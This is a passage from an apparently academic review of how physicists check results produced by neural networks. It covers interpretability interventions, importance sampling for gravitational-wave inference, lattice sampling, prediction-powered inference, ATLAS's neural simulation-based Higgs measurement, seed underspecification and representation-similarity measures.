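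A researcher can set a feature to zero in a frozen network, rerun the same event, and see exactly what changes, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. But it is hard to say what the rerun represents. Setting a feature for bright, clean events to zero could represent a dim event, a noisy one, or something no detector would ever record.

A successful edit also does not show that the edited part is the only one that could do the job. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small jet tagger with 16 attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different particles. They found six heads that together keep 97.3% of the tagger's score, the area under the ROC curve. Random guessing would keep about half, because it scores 0.5 on this measure. The six heads did better than 96% of randomly chosen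 sets of six, but there are 8,008 possible sets, so about 320 others should do at least as well. The six heads are therefore nearly sufficient, but they are probably one of many such groups.

The result can also depend on how the researcher disturbs the model. To measure the effect of one head, Rai and Ganguly ran the tagger on a top-quark jet and on a corrupted copy, then put the head's original output into the corrupted run. With L for the tagger's confidence that the jet is a top quark, the score is

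(L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_original − L_corrupted)

A head's score is the confidence it restores divided by the confidence the corruption removed. If the original confidence is 4, the corrupted one 2 and the patched one 3, the score is one half. But the corrupted jets contained particles swapped in from a sample that was half top-quark jets, which made them slightly more top-like than the originals. This made the denominator negative, so a head that raised the tagger's confidence received a negative score. Someone who did not know how the jets were corrupted would conclude that the head lowered the confidence.

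*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream regions, so its effect did not reveal what the silenced region does. Similarly, removing PolarBERT's unnamed feature ruins the direction estimate but doesn't show what the feature contributes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, then predicting which quantities should change after an edit and which should not.

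Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, show how an apparently successful intervention can leave open whether a model uses the physics it represents. They gave language models physics problems that contained an irrelevant detail. One problem asked for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentioned the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules whatever the area was, but when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it assigned to this answer fell by almost two thirds. A symbolic solver confirmed for every problem that the detail could not affect the answer, so the change had to come from the model. On half of the 140 sets of problems, the model's probability for the right answer fell by at least 39% in one version.

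The team then switched off four attention heads and tested 20 strongly affected sets. They measured the reduction in the drop as a fraction of the original drop, so a value of 1 means the drop disappeared. The average was 1.87, compared with 0.02 for random changes of the same size, and accuracy on other problems did not fall. An average of 1.87 means the drop became a rise almost as large (1 − 1.87 = −0.87). The irrelevant number therefore still affected the model's confidence on average, but in the opposite direction, although Mishra and colleagues describe the result as cancelling the model's sensitivity. The heads clearly affect how the model responds to the irrelevant number, but they may do more than pass on its influence.

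The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or in a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, so a mechanism found in one jet model may not exist in a differently trained one. The team also tried the reverse in Qwen, pushing the model's representations of unaffected problems along the direction of a probe that predicts sensitivity. Only 37% of these problems became sensitive, even with a push twice the probe's own scale.

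Posner and colleagues warn that interpretability describes the model and not the world, and this applies to interventions too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world, which researchers have to test with independent evidence. PolarBERT suggests one such hypothesis, that the directions of bright, clean events are also reconstructed more accurately in the real detector. Researchers could test this with the Moon, which blocks cosmic rays and so leaves a shadow in the muons that reach IceCube. The shadow is sharper when the reconstructed directions are more accurate. If a model like PolarBERT reconstructed these muons, the events with the smallest predicted errors should produce the sharpest shadow.

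## Checking the result without opening the model: calibration, exact correction and real data

Checking PolarBERT against the Moon's shadow would test its answers without requiring anyone to interpret its features. Many physicists rely only on checks of this kind, which test whether the final number and its uncertainty are right. Computational reliabilism calls for this sort of evidence.

The guarantees such a check can give depend on what physicists know independently of the network. If they have a formula for the probability of the data, they can correct the network's errors exactly. If they know the true answers for a random sample of events, they can correct averages. If they have only a simulator, they can show that the stated uncertainties are right for simulated data, but they need a separate argument that real data are similar.

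### Reweighting a network's proposals

When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which detectors such as LIGO record as a faint signal in noise. Physicists want to know the masses, spins, distance and other properties of the black holes, 15 parameters in all, written together as θ. They can calculate the likelihood p(d|θ), the probability of the recorded data d for given parameters, because general relativity predicts the signal and the noise is roughly Gaussian. Bayes's theorem turns this into the posterior, the probability of the parameters given the data:

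p(θ|d) = p(d|θ) p(θ) / p(d)

Here p(θ) is the prior, the probability of the parameters before anyone sees the data, and p(d) is a constant called the evidence. Evaluating the likelihood for one set of parameters is easy, but finding the probable sets in 15 dimensions can take a conventional program days or weeks.

A trained network can propose probable sets in seconds, but its distribution q(θ|d) is only approximately right. Importance sampling corrects it. The posterior average of any quantity f is

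∫ f(θ) p(θ|d) dθ = ∫ f(θ) [p(θ|d) / q(θ|d)] q(θ|d) dθ

so an average over the network's proposals is correct if each proposal counts in proportion to p(θ|d)/q(θ|d). The evidence is the same for every proposal and cancels, which leaves the weight

wᵢ = p(d|θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ|d)

and the corrected average Σwᵢf(θᵢ)/Σwᵢ. A value that the network proposes twice as often as it should gets half the weight. The formula needs the number q(θᵢ|d) but not the reason the network arrived at it.

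Unequal weights cost precision. If the values of f are independent and have variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of n values has variance σ²/n, so the weighted proposals are worth

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

ordinary samples. Five proposals with the invented weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 8²/(16 + 4) = 64/20 = 3.2 effective samples. Dividing by the number of proposals gives the sample efficiency, here 64%.

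*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied this to 42 mergers. Its network, DINGO, is task-specific, trained only to estimate the parameters of such mergers, using simulated signals. For one event, GW151012, DINGO alone was noticeably wrong. Its worst parameter differed from a conventional program's answer by 53.4 on a scale where physicists treat results that differ by up to 2 as indistinguishable. After reweighting, the largest difference was 2.2, less than the 4.1 between two conventional programs.

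The sample efficiency also serves as an alarm, because a network usually makes poor proposals for data unlike its training data.

| Input | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| GW150914, the first merger that LIGO detected | 28.8% |
| Median of the 42 mergers | 10.9% |
| GW200129, a signal with a burst of detector noise | 0.1% |
| Data corrupted on purpose to mislead the network | 0.01% |
| A burst of detector noise with no signal | 0.001% |

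However, the efficiency can also be low for a harmless reason. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested a DINGO network for LISA, a planned space-based detector, on three example sources. The efficiency was 50% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 87, 12% at 500 and 0.05% at 1,000, where only 10 effective samples remained. A clear signal confines the parameters to a tiny region, which is hard for a network to match.

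High efficiency can be more misleading. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable peaks, and the network reproduces one perfectly but never proposes samples from the other. All the weights are then equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half the probability is missing. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which uses the method on 21 parameters, states that convergence is guaranteed only if the proposals cover the whole posterior.

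DINGO's training discourages such gaps, because the penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero at the true parameters, but this doesn't show whether q has a gap for a particular event. The evidence, p(d), can be used to check that. The average weight estimates p(d), and in the two-peak example the estimate would be half the true value, so its natural logarithm would be too low by 0.69. For GW151012, Dax and colleagues repeated the calculation with proposals based on a million samples from a conventional program. The two logarithms differed by only 0.01, so DINGO missed no peak as large as the one in the example unless the conventional program missed it too.

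Reweighting cannot detect an error in the likelihood. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, report that the 2022 study mishandled a factor that accounts for tapering the ends of each stretch of data, so the weights corrected the network towards a slightly wrong posterior. They think the error lowered the efficiencies, but the median was still about 10%, which was no obvious sign of a mistake.

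Kofler and colleagues also made the network more general by training a single transformer, DINGO-T1, with random parts of the data removed, so that it can handle missing detectors and different frequency ranges. Its median efficiency was 4.2% on 48 real mergers, against 1.4% for a fixed network on the 30 events that network could analyse. They suggest that other researchers could use its encoder as a backbone and fine-tune it for new tasks. *GraviBERT* (2025) is already closer to a foundation model. Its developers pretrained it for the planned Einstein Telescope and fine-tuned it for current detectors, with errors up to 47% lower than without pretraining. But its parameter inference is not Bayesian, so there is no q(θ|d) to put into the weights. For an exact correction, a foundation model needs a head that outputs a probability density.

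The task-specific version already supports astrophysical claims. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) uses the shapes of black-hole orbits to argue that one way of forming pairs cannot explain all the observed mergers. The analysis used DINGO with importance sampling for most events and conventional sampling for the rest.

### Accepting or rejecting proposals

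Lattice field theory offers a similar guarantee. To calculate the properties of quantum fields, physicists replace space and time with a grid and average over many random configurations φ of the field. The probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−S(φ)), where the action S is a known formula. Conventional methods change a configuration in small steps, so they take longer to reach a substantially different one as the grid gets finer. *Flow-based sampling for lattice field theories* (Kanwar, 2024) reviews attempts to avoid this slowdown with neural networks that propose a whole new configuration at once.

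An accept-reject step corrects the proposals. Each configuration has a weight w = e^(−S)/q, as in importance sampling. The program replaces the current configuration with the proposed one with probability min(1, w_new/w_current), and otherwise counts the current one again. For example, a chain at a configuration of weight 4 accepts a proposal of weight 1 a quarter of the time.

To see why this works, let p be the correct distribution. If the chain already follows p, the rate of moves from φ to φ′ is

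p(φ) q(φ′) min(1, w(φ′)/w(φ)) = min( p(φ) q(φ′), p(φ′) q(φ) )

The right side stays the same when φ and φ′ are swapped, so moves in the two directions balance and the chain leaves the distribution p unchanged. *Machine Learning and Variational Algorithms for Lattice Field Theory* (2021) points out that a long enough chain is therefore exact whatever the quality of the network, provided the network can propose every configuration that matters.

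A poor network slows the chain but doesn't make its results wrong, and the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the lattice. If a lattice consists of independent regions, their weights multiply, and so do their efficiencies. A network with an efficiency of 90% in each of 100 regions has an efficiency of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, for the whole lattice. This is one reason it is difficult to move from simple test theories to the full theory of the strong force. The networks are again task-specific, usually trained for one theory at particular settings.

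### Correcting averages with trusted labels

Neither method works for most collider and astronomy results, because nobody has a formula for the probability of a detector's response or a galaxy's image. But physicists can sometimes obtain the true answer for a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine such a sample with many predictions to get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model.

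Suppose a network predicts some quantity for 10,000 events, and the mean prediction is 10.0. On 100 other events with trusted labels, the predictions are too high by 0.4 on average. The corrected estimate is

10.0 − 0.4 = 9.6

If g is the prediction and Z the truth, the estimate's expected value is E[g] − E[g − Z] = E[Z], however biased g may be. The two averages come from independent samples, so their variances add. For U unlabelled and L labelled events, the standard error is

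√(σ_g²/U + σ_e²/L)

where σ_g is the spread of the predictions and σ_e the spread of their errors. With σ_g = 3 and σ_e = 1, this is √(9/10,000 + 1/100), or about 0.10. The 100 labels alone would give about 0.3. The predictions alone would give 10.0 with a standard error of 0.03, which looks the most precise but is 13 standard errors from the corrected value.

If the predictions are poor, adding them can make the result less precise than using the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the network, and a suitable λ keeps the variance no larger than with the labels alone.

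The guarantee holds only if the labelled events are a random sample of the population in question and the network was not trained on them. In physics, the sample is often not random. For example, astronomers measure precise redshifts mainly for bright galaxies, so the average error on those galaxies may not apply to faint ones.

### Population results from learned labels

Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, warn that learned labels can bias any later analysis that combines many of them. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average true value among objects that look alike. The variance of the true values z then splits into two parts:

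Var(z) = Var(predictions) + average variance of z among objects that look alike

In an invented example, the true values have a variance of 1, and 0.36 of this remains among objects that look alike. The predictions then have a variance of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the population looks 20% narrower than it is, even though each prediction is the best possible guess. Observing more objects does not correct this. The predictions are also pulled toward the average of the training set. If everything is Gaussian and the true average of a new population is 1 higher than that of the training set, the average prediction rises by only 0.64.

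Hogg and Villar make the related argument that emulators, networks that imitate a computationally demanding simulation, amplify confirmation bias. This might happen because physicists are likely to rerun the full simulation when the emulator's output surprises them but not when it matches their expectations, so errors that fit those expectations go unnoticed.

These concerns already apply to a measurement that depends on a foundation model. Huertas-Company, Walmsley and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, used images from the Euclid space telescope to measure how many galaxies have a bar, a long band of stars across the centre. The classifications come from the foundation model Zoobot. According to Romelli and colleagues (2025), in *From images to multiwavelength catalogues*, its developers pretrained it on 820,000 images with over 100 million classification votes from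 volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project, then fine-tuned it with 1.56 million labels for Euclid images.

For each galaxy, Zoobot predicts what fraction of volunteers would see a bar. Huertas-Company and colleagues counted a galaxy as barred if this fraction was above 0.5. They found 7,711 barred galaxies among 27,480 with visible structure, or 28%. With so many galaxies, the statistical uncertainty is only about 0.3 percentage points, but moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 can change the result by 20%. Even if the 20% is relative, that is a change of almost 6 percentage points, about 20 times the statistical uncertainty.

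The narrowing of predictions could also reduce the number of galaxies that cross the threshold. This would happen if the predicted fractions are less spread out than the volunteers' actual votes and the average is below 0.5.

Huertas-Company and colleagues checked for one kind of bias by testing whether, among nearby galaxies of similar mass, the share with bars depends on how bright or large the galaxies appear from Earth. It should not, and they found almost no dependence, so they applied no correction. This is good evidence that faintness does not hide many bars in this sample, but the test would not detect an error that affects all galaxies equally. The labels are also open to dispute. Earlier Galaxy Zoo studies of nearby galaxies found bars in about 30%, while some experts found them in over 60%, probably because volunteers mainly notice strong bars.

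Prediction-powered inference could correct for Zoobot's departures from the volunteers, though not for the volunteers' own habits. If Zoobot and the volunteers disagreed on 10% of 1,000 randomly chosen galaxies, the correction would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The existing labels do not quite allow this, because the volunteers classified images from a different part of the survey. Walmsley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): First visual morphology catalogue* that the model had to be ready before the data release, and they plan to collect labels for the released area later. Their larger catalogue adds 184,395 smaller and fainter galaxies, but they make no claim about accuracy for these because they have no labels for them. Other researchers are already using the catalogue, for example in *Exploring the detailed visual morphology of galaxies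 in clusters* (2026).

### Coverage in simulated experiments

When physicists have neither a likelihood formula nor trusted labels for real events, they can still test an analysis on simulations, where they know the true values. The usual standard is coverage. If the analysis states 68% intervals, about 68% of them should contain the true value.

Simulation-based calibration tests this for networks that output a posterior. A physicist draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, draws, say, 99 posterior samples from the network, and counts how many lie below the true value. If the posterior is right, the true value and the 99 samples all come from the same distribution, so each count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Over many repetitions, the counts cluster at both ends of that range if the posteriors are too narrow, and at one end if they are biased. Kofler and colleagues ran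 a closely related test on 1,000 simulated signals for each combination of detectors and found DINGO-T1 well calibrated.

A network can pass this test without learning anything from the data. If it always returns the prior, its samples and the true value still come from the same distribution. DINGO often returned the prior for one parameter, the phase of the wave. This lowered the sample efficiency, so Dax and colleagues calculated the phase from the likelihood instead.

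Particle physicists more often use the Neyman construction, which needs no prior. For every candidate value μ of the quantity they want to measure, they simulate many experiments and find a range that contains the test statistic in 68% of them. The confidence interval consists of all values of μ whose range contains the statistic from the real data. Whatever the true value of μ is, the statistic falls within that value's range in 68% of experiments, so the interval contains the true value equally often. This holds even if a network computes the statistic badly, though the intervals are then usually wider.

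*Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) uses this construction in the most thoroughly validated measurement of its kind. The experiment looks for Higgs bosons with far more than their usual mass, which decay into two Z bosons and then into four electrons or muons. This process interferes with the background as waves do, so the shape of the data changes with the signal strength μ, and no single observable is best for every μ. ATLAS therefore trained classifiers on 14 observables and converted their scores into likelihood ratios. The classifiers are task-specific neural networks, with 100 to 700 for each physical process.

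The companion paper, *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), explains why these classifiers need more scrutiny than usual. In a conventional analysis, physicists make a histogram of the classifier's score and take the expected counts from simulation, so a poor classifier only makes the measurement less sensitive. Here the score itself supplies the probability, so an error can shift the result. ATLAS made several checks:

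- Among simulated events with a given score, the share from each process had to match the score.
- Reweighting events simulated at μ = 1 with the learned ratios had to reproduce the distributions at μ = 0.3 and μ = 1.7.
- A second network tried to tell reweighted events from properly simulated ones and could not.
- The full analysis had to recover the true μ from simulated data over a wide range, including data in which a different program had simulated the main background.

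The second network's failure to find a difference is limited evidence, because the network may have been too poor a classifier to find one. ATLAS relies more on the many individual distributions than on this test, which it says covers only a limited part of the possible events.

These checks matter for the Neyman construction too, because its coverage guarantee depends on the networks. ATLAS made its simulated experiments by resampling one large set of events and reweighting them with the learned ratios, rather than running a new simulation for each experiment. A wrong ratio would therefore distort both the statistic and the experiments that calibrate it.

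The measured signal strength is 0.87, with an uncertainty of +0.75 and −0.54, where 1 is the Standard Model's prediction. Limited simulation and the randomness of training contribute less than 0.01 to the uncertainty. The evidence that such Higgs bosons exist has a significance of 2.5 standard deviations in this channel, up from 0.8 in the earlier histogram analysis of the same collisions. Part of this was luck, since ATLAS expected only 1.3. The expected significance was 0.5 in the earlier analysis, and its increase is a fairer measure of what the method added.

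If a foundation model supplied the ratios instead, physicists could use the same checks, because none of them looks inside the network.

### Real data that differ from the simulation

Good coverage in simulation is weak evidence of good coverage on real data if the simulation is wrong. Suppose a particle's true mass is 100 GeV, and an analysis measures it with an uncertainty of 0.5 GeV and 68% intervals that have perfect coverage in simulation. If the real detector reads energies 1% too high and the simulation omits this error, the measurements centre on 101 GeV, two standard errors from the truth. Only 16% of the intervals then contain the true mass. With four times as much data, the uncertainty halves but the 1 GeV shift remains, so the share falls to about 0.1%.

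ATLAS gives each known weakness of the simulation an adjustable parameter, such as the energy scale of jets, and lets the fit vary it within limits set by separate measurements. The Higgs analysis has 127 such parameters. ATLAS checks that the fit does not move any of them far from its measured value, because a large shift would suggest that the model of the uncertainty is wrong. These parameters extend the coverage guarantee to the errors that physicists have thought of and described correctly.

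A control region can reveal other errors in the simulation. It is a set of real collisions that contains almost none of the signal, so physicists can compare the simulated background with data without affecting the measurement. In the Higgs analysis, the fit used a control region to correct the simulated rate of the main background separately for different numbers of jets. The correction factors were 1.12, 0.85 and 0.90, so the fit changed the simulated rates by 10% to 15%. However, the fit used only the number of jets in the control region, while the networks use all 14 observables. ATLAS also compared the networks' scores with real data in the signal region and found good agreement. This comparison tests more of what the networks learned, but with so few signal events, a small error in the signal region would be hard to see.

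Physicists can also add simulated signals of known strength to real data and see whether the analysis recovers them. This tests the analysis against real noise and backgrounds, which may contain bursts or drifts that the simulation lacks. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (Wildberger, Dax and colleagues, 2022) studied one such drift by comparing networks trained on noise from the start of an observing run with networks trained on noise from the whole run. But the injected signal is still simulated, so the test can't show whether real mergers produce waves that the simulation does not describe.

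Misspecification tests check whether the simulator could have produced the real data. One version uses the same network to compress the real data and thousands of simulated datasets, then checks whether the compressed real data lie among the compressed simulations. DINGO's sample efficiency serves as an informal misspecification test. When Kofler and colleagues left out events for which the signal or noise model was probably wrong, the median efficiency rose from 4.2% to 5.2%.

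Such tests miss any error that changes the data in the same way as a different parameter value would. In the mass example, data from a 100 GeV particle in a detector that reads 1% too high look exactly like data from a 101 GeV particle in a perfect detector. No test on those data alone can tell the two apart, with or without a neural network, so physicists need a separate measurement of something they already know. ATLAS uses decays of the Z boson and the J/ψ meson to measure how efficiently it detects electrons and muons.

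### Tests of physical behaviour

Physical laws provide further tests, even when nobody knows the right answer. A weather emulator should conserve the mass of dry air. In a simulated flow with no walls, shifting the starting conditions sideways should shift the prediction by the same amount. A network that divides the flow into patches does not automatically meet this requirement. In a simple limiting case, such as a fluid at rest with no force on it, the fluid should stay at rest.

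How strict a test should be depends on what the emulator is for. Surface pressure reflects the weight of the air above and averages a little under 1,000 hPa. Suppose an emulator wrongly adds 0.01 hPa in every six-hour step. After ten days the error is 0.4 hPa, which hardly matters for a forecast. After a century it is about 1,460 hPa, which is more than the pressure exerted by the whole atmosphere.

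Passing conservation and symmetry tests is weak evidence by itself. A program that returns its input unchanged conserves every quantity and respects every symmetry, but it predicts nothing. Accuracy over one step is not enough either. Walrus's single-step predictions look right but put the wrong amount of energy into structures of some sizes.

A test of how the emulator responds to small changes is harder to pass by accident. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Suppose small differences double every day in the real atmosphere but only every two days in an emulator. After ten days, they have grown 1,024-fold in reality and 32-fold in the emulator, so the forecast's stated uncertainty is 32 times too small. The emulator's single best forecast might still be excellent. The hurricane experiment on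 GraphCast tested another kind of response, and the altered storms kept the balance between wind and pressure that real storms have.

Some behavioural tests work on real data. General relativity predicts the mass and spin of the final black hole from the early part of a merger's signal, and the late part gives a separate estimate. Kofler and colleagues compared the two estimates for seven real mergers, using the same DINGO-T1 network for both parts, and found overall agreement. A disagreement could have come from the theory, the simulated waves, the detector noise or the network. The network would have been the easiest to rule out, because the team could reweight each estimate with the known likelihood.

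## Reproducing a result that contains a trained model

DINGO's users can correct its errors because they know the likelihood. For most results that depend on a trained model, nobody has a formula for the likelihood, so physicists also check whether repeating the work gives the same number. They can run the same weights on the same data, train a new network by the same recipe, or repeat the analysis with a model that another group built independently.

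### What each repetition can reveal

Rerunning the same weights tests whether the paper describes the whole analysis. If another group ran EveNet's final weights on the same muon pairs and got 5 standard deviations instead of 7.6, the paper's description would probably be missing a selection or a correction. Small differences are normal, because rounding depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers. But a perfect match is not evidence that the weights are good, because a biased network would also reproduce its own result.

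Retraining a model with the same recipe changes the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so it shows how much the result depends on chance in training. An independent model can also differ in its architecture, training data and simulator.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, divide the uncertainty about a trained model into four parts. Better training and more data reduce two of them, chance in training and the limited training sample, but not the bias of a network that cannot represent the true relationship or the difference between the training data and the data physicists apply the network to. The table adds mistakes in the description to these four and shows which repetition can reveal each error.

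| Source of error | Same weights | Same recipe | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step in the description | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to trace |
| Chance in training | No | Yes | Partly |
| Limited training sample | No | Only with a new sample | Yes, if the sample is new |
| Architecture and training goal | No | No | Yes, if they differ |
| Wrong simulator | No | No | Only with a different simulator |

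None of these repetitions can reveal a fluctuation in the measured data or a fault in the detector, because they all use the same measurements. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that predate the current models. In 2003, the LEPS experiment reported a particle made of five quarks at 4.6 standard deviations, but the claim later failed to replicate. In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and physicists traced this to faulty equipment in the timing system. Any competent reanalysis of the recorded times would have given the same speed.

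### Equal test scores, different physics

Retraining matters because different networks can get the same test score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Those networks can behave very differently on other kinds of data. Suppose that nearly all the heavy jets in a training set are also wide. One network may learn to recognise them by mass and another by width, and both get the same score. A physicist looking for heavy jets that are narrow would then find them only with the first network.

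D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which gives retrained networks different defects, from the more familiar problem of misleading training data, which gives them all the same defect. To detect underspecification, they retrained networks with only the random seed changed and tested each one with evaluations designed to probe a particular behaviour, called stress tests. They found underspecification in all the applications they examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

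The results of physics models can also depend on the random seed. *UNIDE* (2026) describes a network that works out the equation governing a system from noisy data. With 80% noise, its average F1 score for finding the right terms was 0.957, with a standard deviation of only 0.034 across five seeds. But for Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid with shock waves, the share of cases with an exact match ranged from 0% to 88% depending on the seed. This variation didn't show in the average because the average covered several kinds of equation. A separate score for each equation would have revealed it.

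Test scores for a single time step can also hide the variation between seeds. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) retrained its emulators of four physical systems with a second seed, and the single-step scores agreed closely. Over long runs, however, one type of emulator differed notably between seeds on one of the systems, both in its error and in how often its intervals contained the true value. A physicist who needs the state after many steps therefore has to compare seeds over long runs, and two seeds give only a rough idea of the variation.

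*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, shows that seed variation also raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. OmniLearned rejected light jets about 5% better with pretraining than without. That difference would be weak evidence that pretraining helps if retraining with a different seed also changed the rejection by 5%.

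### Five retrainings and a shared bias

Suppose a group measures some fraction with a statistical error of 0.01. It trains its network five times and gets 0.70, 0.72, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.71. The average is 0.71, and the spread is

s = √[(0.01² + 0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02² + 0²) / 4] ≈ 0.016

If the group publishes the result from one of these networks, the combined error is √(0.01² + 0.016²) ≈ 0.019, almost twice the statistical error alone. Publishing the average of the five results instead reduces the error from training to 0.016/√5 ≈ 0.007 and the combined error to 0.012. The statistical error stays at 0.01 because all five networks analyse the same data.

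Five runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.009 to 0.045.

Suppose the true value is 0.75. All five results are then too low, which can't be detected from their spread. A single network that gave 0.71 ± 0.019 would be about two standard errors from the truth, but the average, 0.71 ± 0.012, is more than three away. Averaging over more retrained networks would shrink the uncertainty further without correcting the error.

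*Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports an error shared across three training seeds. The models generate sequences in which a physical quantity should follow a given distribution, but the quantity drifts from that distribution by about the same amount for each seed. The researchers could see the drift only because they knew the intended distribution.

A foundation model's pretrained backbone can introduce a bias shared by every network fine-tuned from it. Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so a group may fine-tune one backbone five times and report the spread. All five networks then inherit whatever that backbone learned or missed. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict the energy of a material and the forces on its atoms. They found that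 fine-tuning leaves a strong imprint of pretraining in the representation. For the spread to include the backbone's contribution, a group also has to vary the pretraining seed.

*Position* (2026) points out that averaging over seeds also assumes the differences between them are noise. That assumption is reasonable for a measured fraction, but not when the claimed discovery is a structure inside one network, such as a sparse feature that may not appear with another seed.

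### Measuring whether models agree internally

Similar representations in independently built models might be a sign that the models have all found the real structure of the data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Researchers have since tested it on scientific models.

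They need a way to compare representations whose coordinates have nothing in common. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or MKNN, is a local measure. For each object, such as a galaxy, a program finds its k nearest neighbours in representation A and in representation B, and calculates

MKNN = average of (number of shared neighbours) / k

The average fraction of an object's k nearest neighbours that two representations share is 1 if the neighbours are always the same. If the representations are unrelated, it is k/(n − 1) on average for n objects, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 galaxies.

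Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global measure. After subtracting the average representation, a program computes the dot product of every pair of objects in each representation. This gives two tables, K_A and K_B, and

CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² · Σ K_B²)

where the sums run over all pairs. CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that raw CKA scores can be misleading because they rise with the number of coordinates even when two representations are unrelated. For random, independent coordinates, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of objects, so 1,000 of each give about 0.5. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score further. The paper corrects for both effects by shuffling which object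 in one representation is paired with which in the other and repeating the whole calculation. After this correction, global similarity no longer grew much with model size, but significant local similarity remained.

The question of global similarity is still open, however. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that applying the correction to the best-matching pair of layers can remove the trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign.

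### Galaxies, materials and jets

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven families of models, most of them trained on ordinary photographs, on galaxies. It used linear probes to measure how well each model encodes redshift, stellar mass and star formation rate. Within a family, models of adjacent sizes had more similar local neighbourhoods when the larger model scored better on these probes, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.72. There was no such trend when similarity was measured with CKA. The trend is also not universal. The test excluded one family, DINOv3, because it had behaved differently in an earlier test, where local similarity rose with size in only 9 of 27 comparisons.

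Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested whether such agreement between representations is useful for physics. They gave each model images of the same galaxies from the Subaru telescope and the James Webb Space Telescope. Every model's final representations of the two sets had significantly similar neighbourhoods. Redshift probes fitted and tested on the same survey had an average R² of 0.503. When the team applied them to the other survey, R² was negative for every model, with a median of −1.43.

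For example, suppose representation A stores a galaxy's redshift r and brightness b as (r, b), and B stores them as (−b, r). B is A rotated by 90 degrees, so each galaxy has the same neighbours in both, and MKNN and CKA both equal 1. But a probe that reads redshift from the first number in A gives −b when applied to B.

A simpler cause could also produce negative scores. If every prediction is too high by c standard deviations of the true redshifts, R² falls by c², so a constant shift of about 1.4 standard deviations would take it from 0.503 to −1.43. A physicist could correct this shift with a few known redshifts, whereas a rotated representation would require a new probe. R² alone does not distinguish the two. In either case, Duraphe and colleagues show that similar neighbourhoods do not guarantee that a measurement carries over.

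The astronomical models also still differ in what they encode. *Gestalt* (Smith and Sourav, 2026) combined the representations of 22 frozen models into a single representation, which beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures. If the models had fully converged, combining them would have gained little.

Two studies from December 2025 seem to contradict each other about materials models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, mainly using CKNNA, a version of CKA that concentrates on near neighbours. The better a materials model predicted energies, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. But Chorna and colleagues concluded that four leading interatomic potentials encode chemistry in distinct ways.

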